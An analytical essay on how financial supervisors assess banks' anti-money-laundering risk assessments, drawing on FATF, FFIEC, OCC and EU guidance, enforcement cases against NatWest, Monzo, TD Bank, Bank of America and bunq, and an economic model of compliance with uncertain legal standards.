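A supervisor usually reads a bank's risk assessment before looking at any of the bank's customers. It has to decide how far to believe the assessment, although neither side knows how much money laundering the bank has missed. Officials call this risk-based supervision, but they also use that term for choosing which firms to examine and how closely. A supervisor can be good at choosing firms and still be bad at judging their assessments. For example, it might send its best examiners to the riskiest bank but have them spend their time there counting missing passport copies.

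FATF's *Guidance on Risk-Based Supervision* (2021) mostly covers how supervisors choose which firms to focus on and allocate resources among them. It gives less advice on judging a firm's own risk assessment. The two tasks overlap, because a supervisor cannot say how much risk remains at a bank without assessing its controls, and what examiners find on one visit affects the plan for the next.

### Choosing which firms to examine

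A supervisor assesses the risk of each bank in roughly the way a bank assesses the risk of each customer. It begins with inherent risk, which depends on the bank's customers, products, countries and delivery channels, and adds facts about the firm, such as rapid growth or owners with a doubtful past. It also considers financial trouble, because some banks that were short of funds have weakened their controls to attract illicit money, according to FATF. Supervisors get this information from firms' regular returns, other regulators, the police, whistle-blowers and the national agency that receives suspicious activity reports. The French banking supervisor also has a division that reviews the press for its off-site teams.

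The supervisor then rates the firm's controls. A common method is a matrix with inherent risk on one axis and the quality of controls on the other. If a village savings bank and a bank that clears payments for foreign banks both have weak controls, a supervisor using the matrix can rate the first as a moderate concern and the second as a serious one, whereas the Wolfsberg Group's sample table would give them the same residual risk. FATF says supervisors should not rely on the numbers alone and should be able to reflect serious concerns about a firm that the score has missed.

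The rating determines how much attention a firm gets. Many of the largest American institutions have examiners working inside them all the time, while a small low-risk firm may go years without a visit. FATF accepts this, but advises against exempting low-risk firms from inspection altogether and suggests a minimum number of random visits each year. Without such visits, a supervisor would never learn whether it had rated those firms correctly.

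FATF describes a British professional body that supervises firms in a high-risk sector. The body identified the 103 riskiest firms and examined them in depth at the request of the office that oversees such bodies. It found a high level of non-compliance. That could mean the ranking had picked out the right firms, or that the whole sector was just as non-compliant. The body also planned to visit some firms it had rated high, medium and low risk, and it needed that comparison to tell which explanation was right.

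### An examination from start to finish

Suppose the furniture importer's bank is due for an examination. American procedures describe the order of work in the most detail, and examiners elsewhere do much the same.

Examiners begin by reading documents in their own offices. Showalter (2026), a consultant who writes for bankers, lists the results of off-site monitoring, earlier examination reports, databases of the reports the bank has filed, correspondence and independent audits. The examiners also send the bank a request letter. Showalter suggests that the bank's own risk assessment may be the most important document at this stage. The examiners use this material to draw up their own risk profile of the bank and decide what to look at.

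The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, tells its examiners to obtain the risk assessment "if the bank has completed one". If there is no assessment, or it is inadequate, they follow a separate procedure for determining the risk (OCC 2025). The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which American regulators agree common procedures for examining banks, had already put a similar duty on examiners in the 2005 edition of its manual. When examiners find an assessment inadequate, they therefore stop relying on the bank's account of its risks and write their own, and the bank loses most of its influence over what they examine.

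Examiners next look at the bank's audits. FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning* explains that the scope and quality of this independent testing help them decide which areas need more or less review. If competent auditors tested 200 foreign payments last spring and kept good records, the examiners may test only a few. FATF warns that supervisors can't rely on a poor audit to reduce their own testing, and suggests that they check samples of the auditors' work and compare the auditors' findings with their own.

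The examiners then review the bank's method and data. FFIEC's *BSA/AML Risk Assessment* (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American anti-money-laundering law) has them determine whether the bank has identified the risks in its products, services, customers and locations, whether it has analysed them, and whether it has a process for updating the assessment when things change. At the importer's bank, they might check that the assessment includes overpriced imports among the threats, that its number of importers matches the customer database, and that the bank revised it after opening its trade-finance desk.

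According to FATF, many of the large compliance failures of recent years happened with the knowledge of top management, the board or the owners, or because they paid too little attention. So examiners may also read board minutes, interview directors and ask how the bank pays its staff. If a manager's bonus depends on turnover, the written policy on refusing risky customers may have little effect. Interviews with junior staff can show whether they apply the policy that the directors described.

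After that the examiners open customer files. They might pick the importer, ask an employee to bring up its rating and documents on the spot, and see whether the checks match the rating. FATF mentions that they can choose files at random or by risk. If a share p of the bank's files is faulty and the examiners draw n files at random, the chance that they see at least one faulty file is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

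Examiners who review 30 randomly chosen files have a 79% chance of noticing a problem that affects 5% of customers, but only a 26% chance if it affects 1%. At a bank with 100,000 customers, 1% is still 1,000 faulty files. Choosing the riskiest-looking files gives examiners a better chance of finding something serious, but they can no longer use the result to estimate how common the fault is across the bank.

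An examiner can easily see that a file lacks proof of ownership, but it is much harder to show that a risk rating is wrong. The importer, for instance, was medium-risk under the first invented set of weights and high-risk under the second. An examiner who prefers the second set can write that the bank underestimated the risk. The bank can reply that it applied its approved method correctly, and nothing in the file would settle the disagreement.

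Examiners test transactions to check the bank's monitoring. Suppose the importer told the bank it buys from six countries, then sent 90,000 euros to a seventh. If the monitoring system raised no alert, the examiners ask how the bank chose its settings. If an analyst closed an alert with the words "known customer", they ask what the analyst knew. How deeply examiners test depends on the bank's risk. According to FATF, German supervisors judge whether a monitoring system is suitable partly by the firm's business model and number of transactions.

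Finally, the examiners write up their findings and rate the bank. FATF wants them to record the evidence and their reasons. It also suggests that larger supervisors ask colleagues who took no part in the examination to challenge the rating, or present it to a panel that hears cases from many firms. Over time, such a panel would build up something like a court's precedents for treating similar problems, although banks would not normally see its decisions.

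The supervisor can respond with anything from a warning to a fine or the loss of the bank's licence. FATF tells it to consider whether a fault lies in a higher-risk area, whether it is isolated or systemic, and how long it has lasted. A supervisor that trusts a bank's culture and its ability to fix problems may choose a lighter remedy even for a large deficiency. This is reasonable, but it makes the outcome harder to predict, since two banks with the same fault can be treated differently. FATF also opposes a "zero failure" approach, in which supervisors punish immaterial errors in low-risk areas, because firms would go back to following rules. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that in 2026 American regulators proposed something similar, a focus on "significant or systemic" failures.

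### Four ways to test a bank's judgement

An examiner can test a bank's risk assessment in four ways, by asking whether the bank followed a proper process, whether its controls fit its own conclusions, whether it resembles other banks, and whether it missed any crime. A bank can pass some of these tests and fail others. FATF's guidance and the American manual contain elements of several of the tests but do not rank them.

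The process test is the easiest to apply. The examiner checks that the bank has a written method, that senior management approved it, and that the data are current. Two examiners looking at the same bank will probably agree, and the bank can find out in advance what it must produce. The three steps in the FFIEC's procedure are largely a process test, although the examiner can also judge quality in the step about analysis.

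But a sound process can produce a bad assessment. A supervisor who checked only that a document existed would have passed most of the firms in the FCA's 2025 review, including those with generic assessments. FATF calls this kind of supervision a "tick-box approach" and encourages countries to move beyond it. Such checks can still catch banks that have done nothing or have not looked at their assessment for years.

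To test coherence, the examiner takes the bank's conclusions as given and checks whether its actions follow from them. For example, if the bank rates the importer as high-risk, the file should contain the enhanced checks that the bank's own policy requires. The examiner can do this without knowing the true level of risk, which suits a field where nobody knows it. The test also catches the kind of assessment the FCA complained of, which has no effect on anything else.

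A bank can be coherent and still be wrong. If it rates every customer as low-risk and checks them all lightly, it passes the test. The test can also discourage candour. Suppose two banks have identical controls, but only one writes down that it has a problem with overpriced imports that it has not yet dealt with. The examiner can use that written admission against the more honest bank. Both banks may conclude that it is safer to leave a threat out of the assessment, or to rate it lower, until the controls are ready.

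A supervisor can compare a bank with its peers, which the bank cannot do itself because it cannot see their files. FATF suggests comparing the volume and type of a firm's business with those of similar firms, and checking whether it files more or fewer suspicious activity reports than they do. A supervisor can also run a thematic review, which examines one subject at several firms at once. Singapore's supervisor has done this for transaction monitoring, the financing of weapons proliferation and the abuse of companies, and published guidance on the good practices it found.

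Suppose that three banks put 8%, 9% and 10% of their business customers in the high-risk tier and a fourth puts in 2%. A supervisor would ask the fourth bank to explain the difference. It may have set its cut-off to suit the number of analysts it employs, or it may turn away risky applicants before they become customers. The comparison shows that the bank is unusual, but not whether it is wrong. If the other three bought the same scoring software, their similar figures are not independent evidence that their assessments are right.

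American regulators recognised the limits of peer comparison long ago. In its examination procedures, FFIEC (2005) cautioned examiners against criticising a bank merely because it filed fewer suspicious activity or cash reports than "peer" banks. Banks that file more reports than their peers rarely need protection from such criticism.

The outcome test is whether criminals got through. It is the only one of the four tests that concerns the purpose of the whole system, but the evidence is poor, as an invented example shows. Two large banks each have 100 customers who launder money. The careful bank detects 80 and the careless bank 40, leaving 20 and 60 undetected. Each undetected launderer has an independent one-in-twenty chance of later being exposed by police or journalists. On average, one case comes to light at the careful bank and three at the careless one.

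A supervisor who treated two or more cases as proof of bad judgement would wrongly condemn the careful bank about 26% of the time and wrongly clear the careless one about 19% of the time. Small banks are even harder to judge. If each bank were a tenth of the size, with 2 undetected launderers at the careful bank and 6 at the careless one, there would be a 74% chance that none of the careless bank's launderers ever came to light. A clean record at a small firm is therefore almost no evidence that its risk assessment is good.

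Hindsight makes the test harder to apply fairly. If the importer turns out to be a front for criminals, its foreign shareholder will look like an obvious warning, even though many honest importers have foreign shareholders too. A fair examiner has to ask what the bank could have known at the time, which again means judging process and coherence. A missed crime does not necessarily mean that the bank did anything wrong. FATF says that no controls can remove risk entirely, so even a bank that complies in full will have some launderers among its customers.

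Some sources of outcome evidence are better than scandals. The agency that receives suspicious activity reports may notice when a firm did not file a report it should have filed, and FATF recommends that supervisors ask for this information. If three other banks reported payments from the importer and its own bank did not, the examiner can ask that bank why. This evidence depends on the other banks having noticed something, so it too is partly a peer comparison.

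### What the official texts ask for

FATF's guidance is not binding and does not define an adequate assessment. It states that adequate controls "will also vary from entity to entity". When supervisors decide how much residual risk they can tolerate, FATF tells them to consider the possible damage to the country, the harm that excessive controls might do, and the firm's ability to manage the risk. It does not quantify or rank these factors.

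FATF says supervisors may use a firm's own risk assessment to inform their view of the risks, but must keep "an independent view". They should also explain what they expect these assessments to contain, and FATF suggests giving templates to small firms that lack the skills to write one.

Under the guidance, supervisors should also look for excessive caution. If a bank closes accounts on a large scale without considering customers individually, or does not use simplified measures where risks are generally lower, the supervisor should find out why. The supervisor can correct a bank's misunderstanding of the risk-based approach, but FATF says that keeping a customer is ultimately a commercial decision, so the bank may still choose not to. FATF warns on its web page that the guidance does not reflect the 2025 revision of Recommendation 1.

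American regulators leave the form of the assessment to the bank. In April 2020 they revised the FFIEC manual to state that no particular method or format is necessary, according to regreport.info's *Agencies emphasize risk-focused approach in BSA/AML exam manual updates* (2020). The consultancy Sia Partners adds that the risk categories can vary with a bank's size, complexity and structure. The manual also sets no fixed timetable for updates. Under it, examiners look for a process that updates the assessment "as necessary".

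A bank in Ohio may write ten pages of prose or build a spreadsheet with 400 rows, and an examiner should not object to either format. But the bank still needs the examiner to accept the assessment as adequate, and the manual does not specify how much analysis is enough. The manual formally instructs examiners and creates no new legal duties for banks. Luttrell (2026), writing for a compliance software company, says that many compliance staff nevertheless treat it as their most reliable guide to what regulators expect. She lists further significant revisions in 2021, 2023 and 2026. Because no format is required, a cautious bank has only the examination procedures to copy and may well organise its assessment around them.

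The EU is moving in the other direction. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on risk-based supervision gave national supervisors a common sequence: identify the risk factors, assess firms, allocate supervisory resources accordingly, and review the results. When a financial firm is active in at least three member states, its supervisors also form a college where, according to FATF, they exchange information and can agree on a common approach. But each country could keep its own scoring method, so one supervisor might rate a banking group high-risk and another rate it medium-risk even if they agreed on the facts.

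A 2024 directive is meant to end this. It gave the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) until 10 July 2026 to draft a single method for all EU supervisors to classify firms' inherent and residual risk. The European Banking Authority prepared an earlier draft before handing its work on money laundering to AMLA at the end of 2025. In that draft, supervisors calculate one score for inherent risk and one for the quality of controls, largely from data that firms report, and combine them into a residual score. Under EU law, AMLA will choose the first group of up to 40 firms for direct supervision in 2027, based partly on their residual risk. It will begin supervising them in 2028, while national supervisors remain responsible for the rest.

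A common score makes supervisors more consistent with one another. It is mainly a tool for choosing which firms to examine, but it will probably also affect how supervisors judge firms' own assessments. If the importer's bank rates its residual risk as medium and the EU method rates it as high, the supervisor will want to know why. The bank may have a good answer, for example that the method cannot take account of a control the bank designed for furniture importers. But it still has to justify the difference between two ratings that nobody has checked against how much laundering actually took place.

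The bank could avoid the argument by adopting the supervisor's factors and weights as its own. Its assessment would then match the supervisor's, but the supervisor would learn less from it. AMLA's new guidelines on business-wide assessments make it easier for banks to do this, and in Kaplow's terms, the EU is turning part of a standard into a rule.

### How supervisors themselves score

FATF evaluates countries partly on how well their supervisors do all this, and the results up to 2021 were poor. By then, evaluators had assessed 102 countries under the methodology FATF introduced in 2013. FATF reported that supervision needed major or fundamental improvements in three out of four of them. The widest gaps were in applying a risk-based approach and penalising firms that failed to comply, although most countries had adequate laws on supervision.

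In a sample of 59 of these evaluations, only 24% of financial supervisors and 7% of non-financial ones had carried out their own updated assessment of risk in the sectors and firms they oversee. Most had therefore not done what they required of firms. A supervisor without an updated assessment has little to compare a bank's assessment with. It can check that the document exists and that somebody signed it, but it will struggle to judge whether overpriced furniture belongs at the top of the bank's list of risks. FATF did not explain how it chose the 59 evaluations, and the figures are more than five years old, so they are better evidence of how hard the change to risk-based supervision was than of what supervisors do now.

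The quality of supervision depended less on the sector than on the supervisor's resources and tools. But supervisors who take on a new industry may not know at first which firms are in it. FATF describes one supervisor that expected about 50 virtual-asset businesses to register and received around 350 registrations. In Britain, at the end of the oversight office's first year, 18% of the professional bodies it oversaw had not fully identified the firms they were meant to supervise. They corrected this by the end of 2019, after a series of workshops.

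FATF suggests ways for supervisors to measure their own progress, including the number and severity of the breaches they find, the quality of suspicious activity reports, and whether findings move over time from large gaps to small refinements. One weakness is that a supervisor can also find fewer breaches by looking less hard. But FATF also recommends feedback from the police and from the agency that receives the reports, partly to guard against confirmation bias, and says supervisors should reconsider their assumptions when this feedback contradicts them.

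FATF's members agreed at a meeting in June 2026 to take further steps to encourage risk-based supervision, according to the U.S. Treasury. On 1 December 2026, FATF published an evaluation of the United States that assessed the measures in place during a visit in March (FATF, 2026). *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the country achieved a high or substantial level of effectiveness on nine of eleven outcomes, and that FATF counted supervision of the core financial sector among the country's strengths. *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that FATF found the US system mature and highly capable apart from gaps in corporate transparency and the regulation of non-financial professions.

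FATF gave supervision of the non-financial sector its lowest rating, Low. This is weak evidence of how well American examiners judge risk assessments, because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies and trusts still have no comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties, so examiners have little to examine. The rating is also hard to compare with older ones. FATF now rates supervision of banks and non-financial firms separately, but in the earlier round it gave each country a single rating for both, so strong supervision of banks could partly offset weak supervision of lawyers.

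The good result for financial supervision is encouraging but does not settle the bank's question either. FATF evaluates a national system, and two examiners within a strong system could still disagree about the furniture importer.

The other Low rating, for the transparency of company ownership, affects bank examinations more directly. According to Pycraft, FATF found that state company registries in the United States generally do not collect information on beneficial owners, and that the federal reporting system leaves out domestic companies. If the importer were American, its bank would have to identify the owner mainly from the importer's own papers, and the examiner would have no register to check the bank's answer against.

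## Where have supervisors faulted a firm's judgement of risk?

Supervisors explain their reasoning in public mostly when they penalise a bank. Two British and two American cases show what they object to in how banks judge risk. In each case, it matters whether a published text had called for the step the bank missed, because a bank that broke a clear rule can hardly blame its failure on an uncertain standard.

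### NatWest and the gold dealer

Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer in Bradford, opened an account with the British bank NatWest in November 2011. NatWest had refused the company as too risky, but it approved a second application and rated the customer high-risk. According to the bank's file, Fowler Oldfield would turn over about £15 million a year, and NatWest would handle none of the company's cash.

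Fowler Oldfield's risk rating dropped from high to low in December 2013, apparently without anyone deciding that it should. NatWest was re-rating its corporate customers using data such as industry codes and countries, and a related clean-up had reclassified Fowler Oldfield from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores". When sentencing the bank in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*, Cockerill (2021) said this change may have led to the downgrade, but NatWest never established exactly what happened.

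The company had begun to deposit large amounts of cash a month earlier. Over about five years it deposited roughly £365 million, £264 million of it in cash, with deposits of up to £1.8 million a day at the peak. Some of the cash arrived in bin bags that tore under the weight. Employees filed 11 internal reports and the monitoring software raised 10 alerts, but the bank's investigators did not have the customer's risk rating and did not ask for it. NatWest did not send the authorities a report about the company itself until it learned of the police investigation.

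NatWest pleaded guilty to three offences, and the court fined it more than £264 million, according to The Independent's *NatWest fined £264m after breaches of anti-money-laundering laws*. The regulations of the time required a bank to fit its monitoring to the risk, monitor higher-risk customers more closely, and be able to show its supervisor that the monitoring was appropriate. NatWest's own policy gave cash-for-gold businesses as an example of high risk and called for a review of every high-risk customer at least once a year, but the bank never carried out such a review of Fowler Oldfield. Nobody defended Fowler Oldfield's low rating in court, so the case was much more about a mistake that NatWest left uncorrected for more than two years than about a disagreement over risk.

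### Monzo's light checks

Monzo, a British app-based bank, deliberately chose to ask new customers very little and rely on monitoring their payments afterwards. It assumed that its accounts were ordinary and that customers would use them in much the same way. An internal review early in the period concluded that this was enough for the bank's "assessed financial crime exposure", although the reviewers noted that some of their samples were small. They thought that a customer's payments and links to suspicious people better indicated crime than checks on new customers did.

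The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) fined Monzo £21.1 million and found its customer checks inadequate from October 2018 to August 2020. The regulations explicitly required banks to consider the purpose of an account, the size of the deposits or transactions, and how regular and lasting the relationship would be, but Monzo's procedures did not require it to collect any of this information. They also did not require it to verify every owner of a business customer, as the regulations demanded, and the bank later had to check about 19,000 people it had missed.

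The FCA also thought the monitoring could not make up for the missing information. A bank looks for payments that are unusual for a particular customer, which is difficult if it does not know the customer's job or plans. Monzo rated every new personal customer "No Identified Risk" by default, and most kept that rating.

In early 2019 Monzo also stopped requiring new customers to pass an address check. Some then gave Buckingham Palace as their address. The FCA accepted that dropping the check did not go against the guidance then in force, but Monzo's own policy was to serve only UK residents, and it could no longer tell whether its new customers lived in the UK.

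Monzo had some evidence for dropping the check. It had found that about 20% of existing customers had failed it, compared with 47% of those it considered higher-risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of all customers were higher-risk. The share of higher-risk customers among those who failed would then be

0.47 × 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.047.

About 95 of every 100 customers who failed would therefore not have been higher-risk, which supports Monzo's view that failing was not a reliable sign of crime. But a customer who failed was more than twice as likely as the average customer to be higher-risk, which supports keeping the check as one indicator among several. Monzo brought the check back in July 2020.

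The FCA also made Monzo hire an outside reviewer, who looked at 30 alerts that the bank's staff had decided not to take further. The reviewer disagreed with the outcome in 14, and in eight of those thought the staff had not considered the case adequately and could have escalated it. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate for the bank, but it shows that two people can reach different conclusions from the same file.

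From August 2020 the FCA prohibited Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers. Because the bank had no clear definition of such customers, the FCA wrote one with 19 parts. This replaced a standard with a rule and removed most of the uncertainty, but Monzo still opened 26,325 accounts for high-risk customers by June 2022 because of technical flaws and human error.

### Two American banks

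In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle with four American authorities, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The bank had chosen to exclude most cheques and all domestic electronic transfers of one common kind from its automatic monitoring. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024) reports that, as a result, 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

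The OCC listed TD's risk assessments and customer risk ratings among the deficiencies. It found that the bank had violated the requirement to have a programme "reasonably designed" to assure compliance. This requirement is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and it lets a bank decide which payments to monitor automatically. But TD's choice of payments to monitor looks more like a decision about money than about risk. The Department of Justice alleged that senior executives had enforced a budget mandate known internally as the "flat cost paradigm".

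Bank of America's case, from October 2026, is closer to a dispute about judgement. The U.S. Treasury announced penalties of $1.21 billion, nearly all from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act. The bank had to decide which monitoring alerts to investigate. In a December 2024 order quoted in Vixio's *Latest Payments News*, the OCC had found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for this. A bank that investigates only alerts scoring above 80 out of 100 will have fewer cases and miss more crime than one that uses 70. None of the duties set out in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) specifies what the threshold should be.

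Other parts of the case involved clearer duties. A bank generally has 30 days to report a suspicious transaction after it first detects the relevant facts, and Bank of America was late in reporting more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions. According to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, the bank often learned of suspicious activity from police inquiries and other banks' warnings instead of its own systems. The bank also admitted that it had failed to carry out due diligence on accounts it held for foreign banks. The regulations list the factors to consider for these accounts, such as the foreign bank's business, its home supervisor and its record on money laundering.

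### How the findings divide

The table sorts 13 of the main findings in the four cases by whether the bank broke a written duty, broke its own policy, or made a judgement that the authority disagreed with.

| Bank | Finding | Text that called for the missing step | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatWest | Did not monitor a high-risk customer more closely | Regulations | Written duty |
| NatWest | Let the gold dealer's rating fall to low | The bank's list of high-risk businesses | Own policy |
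| NatWest | Never did the yearly review | The bank's review policy | Own policy |
| Monzo | Did not ask what accounts were for | Regulations | Written duty |
| Monzo | Did not verify all owners of business customers | Regulations | Written duty |
| Monzo | Opened accounts for high-risk customers after August 2020 | The FCA's restriction on the bank | Written duty |
| Monzo | Stopped requiring an address check | The bank's policy of serving only UK residents | Own policy |
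| Monzo | Closed alerts that a reviewer would have pursued | None that settles the individual cases | Judgement |
| TD Bank | Did not report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions | Regulations | Written duty |
| TD Bank | Left most payments out of automatic monitoring | A general duty only | Judgement |
| Bank of America | Reported more than $5 billion late | Regulations | Written duty |
| Bank of America | Did not do due diligence on foreign banks' accounts | Regulations | Written duty |
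| Bank of America | Set poor thresholds for investigating alerts | A general duty only | Judgement |

Seven findings are breaches of a written duty, three are failures to follow the bank's own policy, and three are disagreements over a judgement. Of those three disagreements, it is hard to imagine a competent examiner accepting TD's choice, but reasonable people might differ on the other two. Every bank whose judgement was disputed had also broken written duties, so no authority penalised a bank for a disagreement alone.

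These groups overlap. NatWest accepted that its gold dealer was high-risk, but if it had disputed this, the finding about closer monitoring would have become a disagreement over judgement. Similarly, American banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they have "reason to suspect" it. An analyst who honestly sees nothing odd in the importer's payment may still break that duty if an examiner later decides there was reason for suspicion.

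Published cases are also a selected sample, because most examination findings are confidential. Monzo's fine was the FCA's tenth in four years against a bank for failings of this kind, according to MPA's *Bank penalised for inadequate financial crime controls and regulatory breaches*. In July 2025, 75 of the FCA's 130 open enforcement cases concerned financial crime (HSF Kramer, 2025), and some may never lead to a penalty. An authority choosing which cases to pursue has good reason to prefer clear breaches, so disagreements over judgement probably make up more than three in thirteen findings in ordinary examinations, but outsiders cannot count them.

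None of the four banks fought its case to the end, either. Monzo's penalty would have been £30.1 million, but it saved about £9 million by settling. The published notices are therefore largely accounts that both sides agreed on, and they rarely include any defence the bank might have made of its judgement.

### A bank that went to court

The Dutch online bank bunq did contest its supervisor's view, in a dispute very like Monzo's. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, ordered bunq in 2019 to change how it checked customers. Bunq assigned each customer a standard user profile, monitored the account and asked more questions if the profile no longer seemed to fit. DNB thought this did not properly establish the purpose of the relationship.

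In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, accepted bunq's method. It reasoned that the law does not prescribe how a bank must carry out due diligence, according to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*. Silicon Canals reports that the tribunal also held that DNB had not made clear why bunq needed to ask existing business customers further questions.

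Bunq won its appeal on a question of method but lost on several specific duties. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists the breaches that the tribunal upheld, which concerned the source of customers' money, the identity of beneficial owners and enhanced checks on politically exposed persons. DNB later fined bunq €2.6 million for serious deficiencies between January 2021 and May 2022.

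Monzo and the bank in the Dutch case had both decided to learn about customers mainly from their behaviour. The FCA punished Monzo, while the Dutch court partly sided with the other bank. The cases differed, though, because Monzo collected no information about the purpose of its accounts and had no individual customer profiles to compare payments with, and because the British regulations listed factors it had to consider. The two decisions give no general answer on whether a bank may take this approach.

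### Why a bank cannot tell what will satisfy its supervisor

Neither Monzo nor the FCA could prove whether the bank's light checks had let in many launderers or few, because nobody had measured it. An internal Monzo document cited outside data showing that the bank received a larger share of reported fraudulent payments than its share of British current accounts. That is concerning, but fraud is only one source of criminal money, and a bank with many new customers may attract more fraud even if its checks are good. Without a better measure, the checks still have to be judged by whether the bank asked enough questions.

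Supervisors also judge a bank's past decisions using information it did not have at the time. The FCA wrote that Monzo's reliance on monitoring "was initially considered appropriate" but became inadequate as its products and customer base grew. The notice gives no date or number of customers for the change. Monzo grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later, without being told at what point its checks would become inadequate. American banks have a similar problem. Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the OCC took action against Community Federal Savings Bank, whose controls had lagged behind its growth since 2020.

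The FCA also thought Monzo's later clean-up, in which the bank reviewed 217,000 customers and closed the accounts of 44,163, showed that it had risked knowing too little about its customers. But Monzo had chosen which customers to review because they showed particular risk factors, and it closed accounts because they fell outside the risks it was willing to accept, which does not mean the account holders were criminals. Cockerill was more careful about hindsight. She described the early changes in Fowler Oldfield's account as "to an extent ambiguous" and relied mainly on the cash that began to arrive in November 2013.

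A bank may also have to satisfy several authorities. FinCEN has overall authority over the Bank Secrecy Act and delegates examinations of national banks to the OCC, which has separate enforcement powers under banking law. Both penalised Bank of America. FinCEN credited the OCC's $750 million penalty towards its own $1.2 billion penalty, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026), a news report, gives a higher total because it counts the $750 million twice.

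States can add their own requirements. New York's transaction-monitoring rules are more specific and extensive than the federal ones, according to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*. A bank may also have to explain to the OCC why it kept a doubtful customer, or to a prosecutor why it closed the account. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes reports that federal prosecutors had sent subpoenas for the names of people whose accounts banks had closed, and the reasons for the closures.

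Guidance makes things less clear when banks cannot tell how much weight it carries. Under the British regulations, a court deciding whether a bank had committed an offence had to consider whether it had followed approved industry guidance. Cockerill found that the overall design of NatWest's monitoring was in line with that guidance. But she noted that the bank's policies did not warn staff against relying too heavily on relationship managers, a danger mentioned in the FCA's guide but not in the industry guidance. The FCA only encouraged banks to consider and follow its guide. A bank that reads this judgment will probably treat both documents as compulsory. Monzo might draw a similar lesson, because the FCA criticised its handling of address checks even though dropping them had not gone against the guidance.

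Other banks can learn little from findings that a supervisor keeps confidential. In December 2017 the FCA wrote privately to Monzo that it had seen limited evidence of the bank trying to understand its customer relationships from the outset. It also asked how the bank could get meaningful results from monitoring without knowing what activity to expect. Other app-based banks would have found this useful, but the FCA did not publish general findings about such banks until April 2022, and the contents of the letter appeared only in the notice of July 2025. Courts build up precedents because they publish their decisions and explain how one case differs from another. A supervisor that writes privately does neither, and if it later takes a different view of a similar bank, it does not have to explain why.

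### The supervisors' reply

Supervisors can answer that the banks they penalise had usually ignored clear warnings. TD Bank had been under a FinCEN order since 2013, but according to Lowenstein Sandler (2024), it went on understaffing its compliance work and leaving suspicious activity unreported for years. Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo (2024) accused the bank of "ignoring glaring red flags" and putting growth and profit before the law. In 2024, the OCC found that Bank of America had not made enough progress on a due-diligence deficiency it already knew about. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, later called the bank's response to its deficiencies "unacceptable".

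The pattern extends beyond banks. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million, largely because it had not made changes after an order in 2018, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*.

The British banks had warnings too. The accountancy firm KPMG told NatWest in 2011 that its software monitored high-risk customers no differently from others, and this was still true in early 2016. Monzo had received the FCA's letter, and in 2019 its own compliance staff called its failure to ask about the purpose of accounts a "regulatory breach". Monzo did not start asking until after August 2020.

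This is a good answer to a penalised bank that pleads ignorance, but it is less reassuring to a bank that is trying to comply. Cockerill accepted that NatWest had not deliberately flouted the rules, and its parent group had authorised £700 million of spending on defences against money laundering between 2010 and 2015. Neither fact was a defence, because the offences did not require intent. Bank of America admitted to "willful" violations, but in these civil cases FinCEN needs to show only reckless disregard or willful blindness, not that the bank knew it was breaking the law.

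Some warnings are also vague. In its letter to Monzo, the FCA asked for a more "holistic risk assessment", which could mean many things. Monzo replied that it would revisit the balance between what it asked new customers and what it learned about them later. But the FCA was specific on the central point, which was that the bank had failed to collect details of customers' expected financial activity.

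## Why would an uncertain standard make firms do too much?

A bank that cannot tell what its supervisor will accept might guess too low as easily as too high, so uncertainty alone does not explain why it would add checks. Two economic models help explain the extra checks. One covers how much care a firm takes when it does not know how much the law requires, and the other covers how many suspicions a bank reports. Both also predict that firms will sometimes do too little.

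### Aiming at a standard nobody has announced

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied firms that must decide how careful to be before a court decides how careful they should have been. (They had discussed the legal applications a year earlier, in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984).) The simplest case has a flat penalty. A firm chooses an amount of effort x, at a cost of k per unit, and pays a penalty F if the standard S turns out to be higher than x. It knows only how likely each possible standard is, so it minimises

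kx + F × P(S > x).

Suppose that effort costs 1 per unit, the penalty is 1,000, and the standard follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100. Suppose too that 100 is the right level for society, so that any effort beyond it is wasted. A firm that knew the standard was exactly 100 would supply 100 and stop. A firm that is unsure has an even chance of a penalty at 100. If the standard deviation is 20, the next unit of effort cuts that chance by about two percentage points, which saves the firm 20 and costs it 1. The firm keeps adding effort until the last unit saves only what it costs, which happens when

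F × f(x) = k,

where f(x) is the probability density of the standard at x.

| Standard deviation | Effort chosen | Chance of a penalty | Cost of effort plus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 5 | 115 | 0.2% | 116 |
| 20 | 149 | 0.7% | 156 |
| 50 | 202 | 2.1% | 223 |
| 500 | 0 | 58% | 579 |

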